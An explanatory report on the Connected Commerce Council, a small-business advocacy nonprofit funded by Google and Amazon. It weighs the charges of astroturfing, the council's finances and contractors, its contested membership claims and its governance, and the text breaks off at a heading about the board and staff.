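# The Connected Commerce Council: who funds it and whom it represents

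## What the Council is and the two views of it

The Connected Commerce Council (3C) is a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that says it speaks for small businesses that use digital tools such as online advertising, web marketplaces and AI. It offers those businesses free training and information. It also campaigns against laws on competition, privacy, pricing and AI that would affect the companies that provide these tools. Two of those companies, Google and Amazon, fund it. Critics call the Council a front for its funders. The Council answers that it gives small businesses a hearing in government that they would not otherwise get.

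The Council registered in Washington on May 30, 2018, according to *Big Tech's Go-To Defense*, a July 2021 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog that investigates large technology companies. Jake Ward founded the Council and was its first president. He is now its chairman, according to his biography on the Council's website. Rob Retzlaff, the executive director, oversees its administration, programs and outreach. He came to the job from an insurance brokerage in Los Angeles, according to the Council's staff page.

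Legally, the Council is a business league, an association that promotes a line of business and is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. Chambers of commerce have the same status. Business leagues may lobby, so the Council's lobbying is not in itself irregular. Each year the Council files a Form 990, the public return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, officers and governance.

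Businesses pay nothing to take part. On its benefits page, the Connected Commerce Council offers training videos, articles on new tools, local events and legislative news, and invites owners to become advocates. It often combines training and advocacy at the same event. The Council's *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting in Chicago where owners learned how AI could help their businesses, then discussed how their experience should inform policy. The Council's first training program, Skills Connect, had a similar dual purpose in 2018. In announcing it, the Council said it wanted to help the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, understand what digital tools do for small businesses.

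The Council's basic argument has hardly changed since its launch. In *Navigating Digital Solutions in the Age of Big Tech* (2018), a July report by the radio station WXPR, Ward warned that rules aimed at the largest technology companies could unintentionally hurt the small businesses that rely on those companies. The Connected Commerce Council's *AI at Work*, a website for its 2026 policy playbook, applies the same reasoning to state AI laws, arguing that conflicting rules raise the cost of tools for small firms.

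### Ward's other organizations

Ward had earlier started a similar group with Jon Potter, a communications strategist. Their Application Developers Alliance, an association for people who make mobile and web apps, formally launched in January 2012. The founders thought that developers lacked a collective voice, according to Fierce Network's *Jon Potter*, and within a year they had attracted around 20,000 developers and about 120 corporate members. The first board that the Application Developers Alliance (2012) announced had 18 directors, including a Google employee, Don Dodge, and people from AT&T, CBS and several small app companies. The Tech Transparency Project found from archived copies of the Alliance's website that Facebook was a full corporate member by 2016.

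In November 2018, about six months after the Council registered, Ward incorporated another nonprofit, the Data Catalyst Institute, to publish analysis of privacy law. Its funders included Facebook, Google and the Council, and it worked from the Council's address, a shared WeWork office. The Tech Transparency Project judged that the Institute's commentary almost always supported its funders' positions. For example, the Institute attacked California's consumer privacy law as a threat to small publishers that depend on advertising.

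The Alliance and the Council each brought together many small operators, trained them, spoke for them on policy and had large platforms among its supporters. Critics see this as a template for corporate influence. Ward could equally have been repeating a way he had found to fund an association whose members have little money. He had worked with Google's support for years before 2018, which matters for judging his independence but doesn't show whether Google was using him or he was using Google.

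### The critics' case

Critics call the Council astroturf, meaning a campaign that an interested company or group organizes or pays for but that looks like spontaneous public support. The charge dates from July 2019, when the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, published *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*, the first of its two reports on the Council. The project's parent organization, Campaign for Accountability, announced the findings in *CfA Releases New Report Showing Connected Commerce Council is Big Tech's Latest* (2019), where its director, Daniel Stevens, said that Big Tech had "apparently manufactured David to vouch for Goliath."

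The companies certainly had a motive to back a group that speaks for small businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $21.7 million on federal lobbying in 2018, Amazon $14.4 million and Facebook $12.6 million, so they had plenty of lobbyists, but sympathetic messengers were harder to find. Rick Lane, a former lobbyist for 21st Century Fox who had helped activists fight Google, told The Intercept (2018) that a lobbyist won't get far by telling lawmakers that a bill will hurt Google and Amazon, but can by telling them that it will hurt startups. The article was about Engine, a Google-linked group that speaks for startups. Small businesses are even more useful in an antitrust fight, because the main accusation against the platforms is that they crush smaller firms, and praise from a small firm is the most direct rebuttal.

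In its 2019 report, the watchdog counted at least six key staff members or outside consultants who had worked for Google, Amazon or trade groups that the two companies funded. Ward was the most prominent. The watchdog concluded that small business owners do not run the Council. That fairly describes the staff but is hard to reconcile with the watchdog's later work, which by 2021 named three business owners on the Council's board.

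The second report focuses on those owners. Stella Crewse is chief executive of Morgan Miller Plumbing, a Missouri company. She wrote to a newspaper against limits on data collection and criticized Missouri's attorney general for joining an antitrust suit against Google. The company's founder, Jeff Morgan, appeared in Facebook's publicity campaign against a privacy change on Apple's iPhones. Google published a profile of the company that linked to a report Google had produced with the Council. A second board member, Jeremy Howie, runs a firm that helps companies advertise on Facebook and appeared in the same campaign. Howie and a third board member, Victoria Wise, belonged to Facebook's own Small Business Council, as did Morgan.

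WXPR's report on the launch fits the pattern. The two small business owners it quotes in favor of digital tools are Crewse and Wise, whom it introduces only as businesswomen. They may have been sincere. Every association has members who are good with reporters, and a plumber who gave up the Yellow Pages for online advertising may well have strong views about it. But the repetition makes supporters seem more numerous than they are. A letter in a newspaper, a Facebook campaign and a Google profile look like independent signs of support, when all three involve the same plumbing company.

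The Council's messages also match those of its backers. In August 2018 it sent the Federal Trade Commission comments that praised its backers' tools, urged restraint, and quoted unnamed business owners. The files' metadata listed the author as Jonathan Potter, Ward's former partner from the Alliance. A former Google employee had written on Potter's LinkedIn page that Potter "worked closely with us at Google on many projects." In June 2019 the Council offered a House subcommittee a study by the consulting firm Deloitte on the value of digital tools. The study appears to be one that Google had commissioned.

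The metadata is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it shows only who prepared the document, and Ward had an obvious reason to hire a former partner whether or not Google had any say. A better example comes from a mid-2020 Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald in suburban Chicago ran as *Amazon, Facebook and Google turn to deep network of political allies*. It reported that David Espinoza, a boot-maker in Phoenix, put his name to a 2019 opinion article criticizing Arizona for joining an investigation of Google. The Council had approached Espinoza after he attended a Google seminar, and it then wrote most of the article. Readers had no way to know this. Espinoza did not know about Google's relationship with the Council until the Post called, though he said he still supported Google.

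Stevens also argued that it was no coincidence that the Council opened just as federal investigations began. The dates match only loosely. The Federal Trade Commission's hearings on competition started in September 2018, but the House investigation began in June 2019, a year after the Council registered. The companies could have anticipated it, and Stevens says that they did.

Campaign for Accountability has its own transparency problem because it does not list its current backers. The Post reported that it had courted Google's critics, including the software company Oracle. The group says it takes no corporate contributions. Anyone can check most of its factual claims about the Council against public documents, so its funding is a reason to be more cautious about how it characterizes the Council than about the facts it reports.

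### The defense

The Council's fullest early account of itself comes from November 14, 2019, when Ward testified before the House Committee on Small Business at a hearing on the large technology companies. In *Testimony of Jake Ward* (2019), he called the Council "a small business membership organization." According to the transcript, *A Fair Playing Field?* (House Committee on Small Business, 2020), he said it had more than 2,500 member companies and described one business, Beddy's, a Utah startup that makes an all-in-one bedding set children can tidy by themselves. Ward said Beddy's could hardly have broken into traditional retail against global competitors, but a simple website, well-placed ads and online marketplaces had turned it into a company with dozens of employees and customers around the world.

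Ward argued from this that large companies compete to sell services to small ones, which keeps the services cheap and makes them better, and that small businesses use them to take on bigger rivals. A law that weakens the platforms could therefore, in his view, harm firms that Congress means to protect. "I am not here to defend big tech today," he told the committee, saying he had come to defend small businesses from the side effects of an overreaction. When asked how much regulation the platforms needed on a scale from zero to ten, he said two.

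Ward backed this with Deloitte's finding that small businesses that use digital tools have higher revenue, twice the profitability and three times the job creation. The figures don't prove as much as he wanted, because thriving firms may be the ones that have time to adopt new tools, and Google appears to have paid for the research. But there is no serious dispute that many small firms gain from these services, and committee members of both parties said so at the hearing.

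The Connected Commerce Council (2020) extended this argument in a July 2020 letter to the House antitrust subcommittee. It argued that small businesses are also consumers, and that they benefit when Facebook and Google compete for advertising or when Etsy, Shopify and Amazon compete to host their shops. The Council said an inquiry that heard only from large companies and considered only individual shoppers would overlook small businesses.

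Retzlaff has made the same point by asking whether Congress would consult small businesses about antitrust at all if the Council did not bring them in. It is a good question because the owner of a small shop has no time to follow bills in Congress and the state legislatures, and no single owner gains enough from defeating one to justify hiring a lobbyist. Crewse told WXPR that the Council appealed to her because it kept her informed about legislation "without all the research time that's involved."

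Two active members, Frankie DiCarlantonio and Alan Meyer, may be the best evidence in the Council's defense. Both knew who paid for the Council and took part anyway. Meyer said that small businesses could not fund this kind of advocacy themselves. If that is right, the choice is between advocacy with company money and none, and an owner who agrees with the companies loses nothing by accepting their help. Such members are hard to reconcile with the view that the Council is a front that fools the people it claims to speak for, although Espinoza's experience shows that not everyone was as well informed.

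Meyer explains why small businesses might need a rich sponsor, but these sponsors have little reason to pay for small businesses that want the opposite of what the sponsors want. Some owners of such businesses testified at the same hearing as Ward. Molson Hart, who runs a toy company in Houston, told the House Committee on Small Business that Amazon's fees and advertising took 50 cents of every dollar he sold there in 2018, up from 33 cents in 2013, and he asked for narrow legislation. Allyson Cavaretta, who owns a resort in Maine, complained that Google's booking buttons steered her guests to outside travel sites. Theo Prodromitis, however, said that selling on Amazon had rescued her spa products business. Ward rejected "out of hand" the idea that small businesses distrust the platforms, but going by that afternoon's witnesses, small businesses disagree with one another, and the Council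 represents one side.

### Where the two views part

The Council's critics and defenders agree that Google and Amazon fund it. A Google spokeswoman confirmed her company's support to the Post in 2020. According to Fight for the Future (2022), a campaign group that wants tougher antitrust laws, a Council spokesperson confirmed the role of both companies to reporters in March 2022. The Council also does not hide that it seeks out small-business owners and helps them publish their views. Ward defended the practice to the Post, saying that regulators and readers would otherwise never hear from these owners. Axios' *Small business holds key to tech's antitrust fate* (2021) described the technology companies and their opponents as competing for small businesses' support, because small businesses can have outsize sway with lawmakers.

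The two sides disagree about the Council's money, membership and control. They dispute how much of its income comes from the companies and whether it could exist without them. They also dispute which businesses the Council may claim to represent, and whether those businesses know they are being represented. Representative Jared Golden of Maine raised this with Ward at the 2019 hearing, where Ward claimed 2,500 members but closed by speaking on behalf of "tens of millions" of businesses. Golden had looked for a member list on the Council's website and found only a form for joining. He told Ward, "I would love to know who I am talking to," and gave the rest of his time to another witness. The dispute over control is about who decides what the Council will say. Ward told the Post, "We are not, and will not work for, Big Tech," while the Tech Transparency Project holds that the Council is little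 more than a front for the companies.

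## Who pays for the Council

Public tax returns show how much the Council received in total and where most of the money went, but not how much Google or Amazon has given. They give no sign that any of the money came from members.

### The funders over time

When the Connected Commerce Council announced its Skills Connect training program in September 2018, it said it had the support of a "Partner Council" made up of Amazon, Facebook, Google and the digital payments company Square. The partners supplied materials, expert speakers and "general support for the series." The announcement did not mention money. In 2019 the Tech Transparency Project took "general support" to suggest that the partners were also paying for the Council's lobbying. The phrase was weak evidence for this, because it referred to a series of training events, but the suggestion turned out to be right about two of the four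 companies.

In July 2021, the Tech Transparency Project found that the Council still credited Amazon, Facebook, Google and Square on its website for their "support and expertise." In March 2022, a Council spokesperson told reporters that Amazon and Google were its "sole" financial support, according to Fight for the Future. Facebook and Square seem to have stopped funding the Council between those dates, unless the website was out of date or they had only ever provided speakers and materials.

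Google and Amazon stayed, and *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially*, The Markup's September 2025 investigation of Google's lobbying in California, found that the Council listed both as funders and partners. In June 2026, the text of the Council's home page named no funders, but the page featured an article calling Meta's court victory over the Federal Trade Commission a win for small businesses. If Meta, Facebook's parent, had stopped paying by 2022, the Council was still defending it years later. That is slight evidence against the idea that the Council speaks only for its current funders, though a ruling that protects Meta from an antitrust claim is also useful to Google and Amazon.

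The Council has been more open about its partners on its website than in its letters. In July 2020 it wrote to the House antitrust subcommittee, a week before the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified there. In the letter, Ward praised the digital tools "offered by the very companies you have invited to testify" but did not mention that three of the four were the Council's partners. Other groups have disclosed less. In 2022 the Bloomberg reporter Emily Birnbaum wrote in *Amazon secretly funds new coalition opposing tech regulation* that Amazon had given the Competitiveness Coalition more than $1 million, according to three people familiar with its funding, and that the coalition had not disclosed the money.

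The Council also gets more than cash from its partners. In 2020 it published two reports with Google on how digital tools had helped small businesses through the pandemic, and the Tech Transparency Project says Google funded both. If Google paid the researchers directly, that money would not have passed through the Council's accounts, and the income figures below would understate the value of Google's support.

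### Seven years of income

The Council's fiscal year runs from April to March. The figures in this table come from its Form 990s, as published on the *Connected Commerce Council* page of ProPublica's database of nonprofits.

| Year to March | Revenue | Expenses | Contributions as share of revenue | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,651,317 | $793,116 | 99.9% | $858,201 |
| 2020 | $1,378,559 | $2,523,777 | 99.7% | −$287,017 |
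| 2021 | $6,315,115 | $3,437,340 | 100.0% | $2,590,758 |
| 2022 | $10,088,358 | $7,525,582 | 100.0% | $5,128,534 |
| 2023 | $4,052,083 | $7,169,297 | 99.5% | $2,011,320 |
| 2024 | $5,261,094 | $4,585,599 | 99.4% | $2,686,815 |
| 2025 | $3,391,971 | $5,200,523 | 98.5% | $878,263 |

Revenue over the seven years came to about $32.1 million, all of it from contributions except about $106,000 in investment income. Contributions were exactly $1,650,000 in the first year, $1,375,000 in the second and $6,315,000 in the third. Totals this round probably reflect a handful of large payments rather than thousands of small ones.

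The Council's income was highest from April 2021 to March 2022, when Congress took up antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms. In June 2021, as the House Judiciary Committee prepared to vote on its bills, the Council sent Congress a letter from more than 6,000 small businesses and supporters opposing them. Its online briefing that October, *Small Business Info Session with 3C* (2021), warned that the bills could make hundreds of thousands of small businesses lose access to customers, marketplaces and online advertising. The obvious interpretation is that Google and Amazon gave the most money when the bills threatened their businesses.

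The figures only partly fit that reading, because revenue had already more than quadrupled in the year to March 2021, before the House committee took up the bills. The Council had other things to spend money on that year, including its pandemic reports and an expansion into Europe. But the first big antitrust suits against Google and Facebook were also filed that year, so the companies had reason to worry before there was any bill.

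Revenue then fell by 60 percent in the year to March 2023, even though in June 2022 the Connected Commerce Council was still publicizing a survey against the legislation that Senator Amy Klobuchar was urging her colleagues to pass. Accrual accounting, which lets the Council record income before the cash arrives, may explain some of the mismatch. Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofits' raw returns, shows that the Council was owed $1.94 million at the end of March 2022, so it had not yet received part of the record year's income.

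The Council's spending followed the campaign more closely than its income did. It spent more than $7 million in each of the two years that overlapped with the campaign, drawing on its savings in the second, and then cut back to $4.6 million. Its "program/project expenses" fell from $3.56 million in the year to March 2023 to $113,346 the next year and $2,629 the year after that. Some of this drop may reflect a change in bookkeeping, since consulting fees rose over the same period. Proving that the companies paid specifically for the campaign would require the dates and terms of their payments, which the returns don't include.

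### Whether members could pay instead

Form 990 has a separate line for membership dues. In its last three returns, the Council reported no dues and listed all its contributions under "all other contributions." It also reported no income from selling services in any of the seven years.

In 2022 the Council claimed to represent 15,000 small businesses, according to The Markup. Those businesses paid the Council nothing. If they had supplied the $10.09 million it received in the year to March 2022, they would have paid an average of about $670 each.

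Alan Meyer argues that small businesses could not fund this kind of advocacy themselves. The Council spent $5.2 million in the year to March 2025, which is about $350 for each of 15,000 businesses, or just under a dollar a day. Many small firms could afford that, so cost does not explain why the Council needs money from Google and Amazon. A better explanation is that owners who pay nothing gain as much from a defeated bill as those who pay, and that filling in a free form is a much weaker commitment than writing a check. Meyer is probably right that dues would not work, but the reason is awkward for an organization that claims to speak for thousands of businesses.

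The Council could not last long without its backers. At the end of March 2025 it had net assets of $878,263, enough for about two months at that year's rate of spending. The amount others owed it had fallen from $1.4 million to $37,000 in a year, according to Siviq's copy of the return. It had been in a worse position in March 2020, when its debts exceeded its assets, and the next year's $6.3 million in contributions rescued it. If Google or Amazon left, the Council would have to find another large donor or shrink within months, which gives the two companies leverage over it whether or not they use it.

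### What donors do not have to reveal

Schedule B of Form 990 covers large contributors. In the public data for the Council's last three returns, the word "restricted" replaces each contributor's name, address and contribution amount. Such secrecy is normal for a business league. In 2020 the Treasury stopped requiring business leagues to give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) their large donors' names, although they must still keep the names on file.

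The spokesperson's March 2022 statement provides a little of the information missing from Schedule B. If Amazon and Google were the only backers for that whole fiscal year, together they gave about $10 million. But the website still listed Facebook and Square three months into the year, and they may have contributed to the total. It is unknown how much Google and Amazon each gave.

The companies' own disclosures are another source of evidence about the Council's funding. In a letter posted on Senator Elizabeth Warren's website, Amazon vice president Brian Huseman wrote that the company contributes to trade associations, coalitions and other groups, "many of which engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the company." He added that Amazon voluntarily publishes its contributions of more than $10,000 to such groups each year, so any Amazon payment to the Council above that amount should appear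 in those lists.

The Council's budget is small compared with Amazon's own lobbying. Amazon reported spending about $19.69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 in its *U.S. Political Engagement and Policy Statement* (2023) and about $17.73 million in 2025 in the latest *U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*. The Council's revenue in the year to March 2025 was about a fifth of the 2025 figure. A share of the Council's budget is a minor expense for a company of Amazon's size.

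State lobbying reports may not show Google's connection to the Council. In 2025 the Council wrote to California legislators against AB 566, a bill requiring web browsers to let users tell all websites not to share or sell their data. Google took no public position on the bill, though it urged small businesses to sign the Council's petition against it. The Markup found that Google had disclosed spending nearly $700,000 on lobbying in California that year, on AB 566 and other bills. Google also reported paying almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce and $2,500 to TechNet, a technology trade group, both of which opposed the bill. Google reported no payment to the Council for lobbying.

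A legislator who checked Google's lobbying reports would have found the Chamber and TechNet, but no sign that Google was also funding the Council. This omission does not mean that Google broke the rules. The reports cover payments for lobbying, and a company that contributes to an association's general budget can say that it did not pay for any particular letter or petition. Google probably contributed in this way, but it did not respond to The Markup, and the Council's spokesperson, Jennifer Hodgkins, declined to answer the publication's questions. Sean McMorris of California Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, told The Markup that Google's tactics were legal but that the public had every right to scrutinize them.

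### Where the money went

In the year to March 2025, the Council reported one employee and spent $17,673 on its premises. Retzlaff's pay rose that year from $225,000 to $400,000, while the Council's revenue fell by more than a third. The Council's staff page lists six people, including a vice president of government affairs and a public affairs lead, so most of them are presumably contractors or work for one, unless they joined later.

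Nearly all the money goes to outside firms. The next table shows the main ones, based on the returns that Siviq reproduces for the years ending in March 2023, 2024 and 2025. A dash means the firm was not among the five highest-paid contractors that year.

| Contractor | Service reported | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RXN Group | Strategic marketing and communications | $4,284,178 | $3,516,818 | $2,898,644 |
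| Forward Strategies | Strategic support | $720,000 | $540,000 | $572,897 |
| The Majority Group | Consulting | – | $519,084 | $605,909 |
| FP1 Digital | Digital advertising | $692,000 | – | – |
| Raconteur Creative | Digital advertising | $309,371 | $238,423 | $214,971 |

RXN Group received $10.7 million over the three years, about 63 percent of the Council's spending. Its yearly share ranges from 56 percent in the last year to 77 percent in the middle one, but the yearly figures are unreliable. In the year to March 2024, the five highest-paid contractors together received $5.05 million, more than the Council's total expenses of $4.59 million. The likely reason is that the Council cut its unpaid bills by more than $1 million that year, so some of the payments were for work it had already counted as an expense.

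The returns do not name RXN's owners, but if they are complete, no officer or director of the Council controls it. ProPublica explains that a nonprofit has to report business with interested parties, which can include its officers, their relatives and companies they control. The Council reported Forward Strategies under this rule but did not report RXN. It is also unclear what RXN did with the money, because a contractor does not have to publish its spending, and "strategic marketing and communications" could cover anything from staff to advertising.

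Some of the Council's money has gone back to Facebook, one of its partners. The Tech Transparency Project found that in the days before announcing the June 2021 letter to Congress, the Council bought Facebook ads asking people to sign it. One read "Stand Up for American Free Enterprise" over a picture of China's president, Xi Jinping, and the Chinese flag.

The Majority Group connects the Council to professional lobbyists. Miller Strategies, a lobbying firm, listed its client as "The Majority Group on behalf of Connected Commerce Council." ProPublica's *Lobbying by The Majority Group, on behalf of the Connected Commerce Council* names lobbyists including Steve Elmendorf, a former chief of staff to the House minority leader, and Barry LaSala, a former counsel to the Senate Small Business Committee. The Council makes its case to Congress through these paid lobbyists as well as through small-business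 owners, such as plumbers and boot-makers.

The Council paid Forward Strategies $1.83 million over the three years and described its relationship to the firm only as "director." The returns do not identify the director or the firm's owner, and "director" could refer to an ordinary board member or to the executive director. Apart from Retzlaff, board members received no pay from the Council in those years. Nonprofits may do business with their directors, and the Council disclosed these payments. But the payments suggest that someone in its leadership has had a financial interest, beyond any salary, in keeping the contributions coming.

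## Who counts as a member

In March 2022, Retzlaff said that the Council had about 16,000 members. The same month, Politico reported that 61 of the 70 businesses it had contacted from the Council's membership directory said they were not members. Both statements can be true because the Council defined "member" very loosely.

A member can be someone who filled in a form, pays dues or has a vote. Paying dues shows commitment, and voting gives members some control because they can replace leaders if they dislike what the group says in their name, but filling in a form does neither. The Council charges no dues and has no voting members, so its membership totals can only be counts of listed members, meaning businesses where someone once filled in one of its forms.

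Campaign groups often count members this way, including everyone on a mailing list. The total fairly measures how many businesses a group has reached. But in July 2020 Ward told the House antitrust subcommittee that "3C and our small business members urge you" to consider how platforms promote small businesses. A legislator who reads that will probably assume the members are owners who chose to join and know what the group stands for.

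### How the total grew

The Council's published membership totals rose more than sixfold in under two and a half years. The directory is the only entry in this table that lists names; the other entries are only claims.

| Date | Number of businesses | Where the number appeared |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | More than 2,500 | Ward's testimony to the House Committee on Small Business |
| July 2020 | More than 10,000 | Connected Commerce Council letter to the House antitrust subcommittee |
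| July 2021 | More than 10,000 | The Council's website, according to the Tech Transparency Project |
| Around the end of 2021 | 15,000 | The Council's description of itself |
| February 2022 | About 5,000 | The membership directory on the Council's website |
| March 2022 | About 16,000 | Retzlaff |

Membership grew fastest in the eight months after the 2019 hearing, when it quadrupled. In a July 2020 *Q+A* with Vegas Inc, Ward said that COVID-19 had doubled the membership in five months, to 10,000. He also said that 81 members were in Nevada, which is about 0.8 percent of the total. That is close to Nevada's share of the US population, so the Council seems to have recruited well beyond a few big cities.

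The pandemic pushed many shops online, and some of their owners may have come to the Council for help. But the Council was also collecting signatures that spring for letters asking governors not to endanger businesses' access to digital tools. The Council's *More Than 3,300 American Small Businesses Ask Governors to Protect Digital Tools* (2020) reported 3,307 signers by mid-June. The campaign eventually drew more than 3,700 businesses, according to the Tech Transparency Project.

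If the membership doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 and the Council enrolled everyone who signed the letters, the signers would account for about two-thirds of the growth by mid-June. That the Council enrolled them is a guess, because its announcement calls them small business owners, not members. The guess fits the Council's later statement to reporters that many members had joined through its campaigns in 2019 and 2020. It also fits the Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, which described one of the letters, to the governor of Texas, as signed by 200 members.

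Something similar may have happened in 2021. The June letter to Congress had more than 6,000 signers, and by the end of the year the Council's claimed membership had risen by about 5,000. The evidence is weaker this time because the figure on the website that July may have been out of date, and the new total also included businesses in Europe, where the Council had begun recruiting in late 2020.

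How members joined affects what the total is evidence of. If many joined by signing a letter against regulation, their opposition to regulation is unsurprising, and the Council would be counting the same people twice in its argument, first as signers and then as members.

### What reporters found when they called

By early 2022 the Council's website had a member list, which Representative Golden had looked for in 2019 and not found. The list gave outsiders their first real chance to check who belonged, but it had only about 5,000 names, less than a third of the membership that Retzlaff claimed. Outsiders could not check the other 11,000 or so.

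Emily Birnbaum, then at Politico, called businesses on the list, and Techdirt's *Amazon, Google Busted Faking Small Business Opposition To Antitrust Reform* quotes her results. Sixty-one businesses denied being members, and many of them also said they were not familiar with the Council. One owner told Politico she had thought she was signing up for a webinar.

The Council took the directory down in late February, after the calls had begun. It said it was updating the list, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon- and Google-Funded “Grassroots” Activist Group*, an article on a trade blog for online sellers. That may have been true, since many of the businesses listed did not recognize themselves as members, but removing the directory also prevented anyone else from repeating the test.

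In an investigation CNBC published the same week, more than 20 owners of businesses in the directory said they had never heard of the group. That count does not give a percentage without the number of owners who did recognize the group, and some owners may have spoken to both outlets. But CNBC's finding does show that Politico's result was not due to an odd way one reporter asked the question.

The findings reached at least one lawmaker whom the Council had tried to persuade, Representative Ken Buck of Colorado, who was copied on Ward's July 2020 letter. By 2022 he was the top Republican on the antitrust subcommittee and a sponsor of bills against the platforms, and he told Politico that "Big Tech's so-called grassroots support is fraudulent." Stacy Mitchell, co-director of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which organizes small businesses in favor of regulating the platforms, called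 the use of the businesses' names "stunning." Both opposed the Council's campaign and had strong reason to present the findings as unfavorably as possible.

### How far the results can be trusted

Of the 70 businesses, 61 (87 percent) denied being members. If Politico had picked the 70 at random, probably between 77 and 93 percent of the 5,000 businesses in the directory would deny being members. That would leave between 350 and 1,150 that might have said they were members.

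Chance alone can't explain 61 denials from 70 businesses. If half the businesses in the directory had known they were members, a random sample of 70 would produce at least that many denials less than once in ten billion tries. But nothing shows that the sample was random. A reporter who suspects that a list is padded may start with the names that seem least likely to be members, or may mostly reach certain kinds of businesses, such as those that answer the phone.

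It is also unclear how many businesses Politico tried to reach. Fight for the Future put the number at almost 200 in its statement on the day the story came out, and said that dozens of them had never heard of the Council. Perhaps Birnbaum called almost 200 and got answers from 70, which would make both figures right, but the statement does not explain the difference. The businesses that did not answer could have been unlike those that did. If all of them would have confirmed their membership, which is unlikely, the share of denials would drop to about 30 percent, still an embarrassing figure for a membership list.

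A denial also does not prove that nobody at the business signed up. Owners forget forms, especially free ones from two or three years earlier, and a colleague may have filled in the form without telling anyone. The owner who remembered a webinar had given the Council her details but had no idea that she was joining anything. Techdirt's headline accuses Amazon and Google of "faking" opposition, which goes further than the evidence. The calls show that many listed businesses did not know they were members, but not that the Council made up names. Only its sign-up records could settle whether every listed business had filled in a form.

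The explanation that owners forgot they had joined answers the charge of fraud better than the charge of exaggeration. An owner who doesn't remember joining hasn't been following what the Council says and can't have meaningfully agreed to it.

### Whether the sign-up terms were enough

The Council replied that every business in the directory had accepted terms under which its name would appear there. It acknowledged that the barrier to joining was "very low."

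If the terms said this, the Council was entitled to publish the names. But an owner might accept a directory listing for the free publicity, for example, without wanting to take a side on antitrust law. The Council used its membership for more than a directory. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee was preparing to vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest platforms from favoring their own products. Next TV's *Small Businesses Blast Big Tech Antitrust Bill* introduced the Council as the representative of thousands of small businesses, from juice bars to tattoo parlors, and quoted Retzlaff's attack on the bill's sponsors. Members who signed up in 2019 or 2020 could not have had an opinion on the bill when they joined, because senators did not introduce it until October 2021.

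Expecting the Council to get its members' approval for every position would be unfair, since chambers of commerce also take positions that some members dislike, and nobody calls them fronts for that alone. But a chamber's members know they belong, so they can complain or leave. A business that does not know it is a member cannot do either, and the Council can keep counting it indefinitely.

The letters to governors are better evidence of what small businesses think. The Tech Transparency Project found that the Council gave owners suggested wording, but each signer endorsed a particular request by name. The Council published the lists of signers, so a governor's office could have called any of them. NKyTribune's *Connected Commerce Council urges policymakers to preserve access to digital tools* reports that over 80 people signed the Kentucky letter, including the owner of a collie farm in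 Hartford. But a membership total that includes the signers implies that signing a letter in the first months of a pandemic committed a business to the Council's later campaigns, which it did not.

Ward's 2019 testimony also suggests that the Council did not distinguish members from people who came to its events. In his written statement, he said that the Council had welcomed the committee's two leading members to its events "so you can meet our members," though many people at such events were presumably there to learn about online advertising. He also promised to share what he had learned from "thousands of 3C small businesspeople." The Council claimed little more than 2,500 member companies at the time, so if they were all members, he would have had to hear from most of the membership.

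### From members to a network

The Council now uses the word "member" much less. In May 2020 it called itself a "nonprofit membership organization." By September 2024 it was inviting owners into "the Network" on its *Benefits* page and calling them "our small business supporters" on its *3C Partners* page. The bad publicity may not explain all of the new wording, because the partners page talks about small businesses getting through the pandemic and the Council may have written it before Politico's story.

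The Connected Commerce Council's 2024 recruiting page, *Join the fight to protect your business*, states its purpose much more openly than a webinar form would. It warns that lawmakers are threatening Amazon Prime and Fulfillment by Amazon, the company's storage and delivery service for outside sellers, and asks owners to join "3C's network of Amazon sellers." By 2025 a similar page, *Your voice matters. Join our network*, was asking owners to join "to fight against over-regulation." Owners who signed up through either page would have reason to expect the Council to lobby.

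That answers much of the complaint about consent, but it makes the network less representative. According to both pages, the Council works with Amazon sellers "who understand how the current eCommerce landscape benefits their business." A seller who thinks Amazon's fees are too high is unlikely to join. The network can show that some sellers support the Council's positions, but we can't tell from its size how common their view is.

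The general sign-up form has also changed. In June 2026 it offered a monthly newsletter and "other critical updates," and did not mention membership or a directory. The Council states on the form that the information is "for internal use only" and that it will not share it with third parties without notice and express consent. This keeps owners from finding their names on a public list they have forgotten about, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who has signed up.

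In August 2025 Ward's biography on the Connected Commerce Council staff page still used the older language, describing a "membership organization" that serves "thousands of small businesses" and advocates "on behalf of its membership." The Council's formal submissions are vaguer. In September 2026 it commented on a Federal Trade Commission proposal about personalized pricing, where a business uses customers' data to decide what to charge them. The Connected Commerce Council's *3C Urges FTC to Protect Small Businesses’ Access to Digital Pricing* (2026) opens its case by stating that the Council "represents digitally empowered small businesses." It doesn't specify how many, or whether they have signed up for anything, so the phrase could cover anything from a few hundred active supporters to every shop in the country with a website.

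The Council no longer appears to publish a membership total or a list of members. Its home page, *Empowering Small Businesses*, gave no membership figure in June 2026, and in September the website's menu linked to its staff, boards, partners and profiles of individual businesses, but not to a member directory. Retzlaff's 16,000 is therefore the latest specific total, and it is more than four years old.

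In its review of 2024, the Connected Commerce Council reported that more than 50 small businesses had dealt directly with lawmakers that year, in states from Maine to California. This smaller number may be more useful than the Council's membership total, because these owners presumably understood what they were taking part in and knew whom they were working with. They amount to about one in every 300 of the members that the Council claimed in 2022.

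## Who decides the Council's positions

The owners who speak for the Council have no vote on its positions. In its tax return for the year to March 2025, which Siviq reproduces, the Council described itself as a "non-profit membership organization," but answered no when asked whether it has members, whether anyone can elect or appoint its directors, and whether anyone outside the board must approve its decisions.

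The Internal Revenue Service's instructions for Form 990 define a member as someone with a right to take part in an organization's governance or to receive a share of its income or assets. Filling in a sign-up form doesn't give anyone that right, so the Council probably answered correctly, but it also means the Council is not a membership organization under that definition.

The questions about directors and approval also cover people and companies that are not members. By answering no, the Council told the tax authorities that Google and Amazon cannot appoint a director or veto a decision. If that is accurate, only the board has formal control, and it presumably chooses its own successors.

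### The board and the staff

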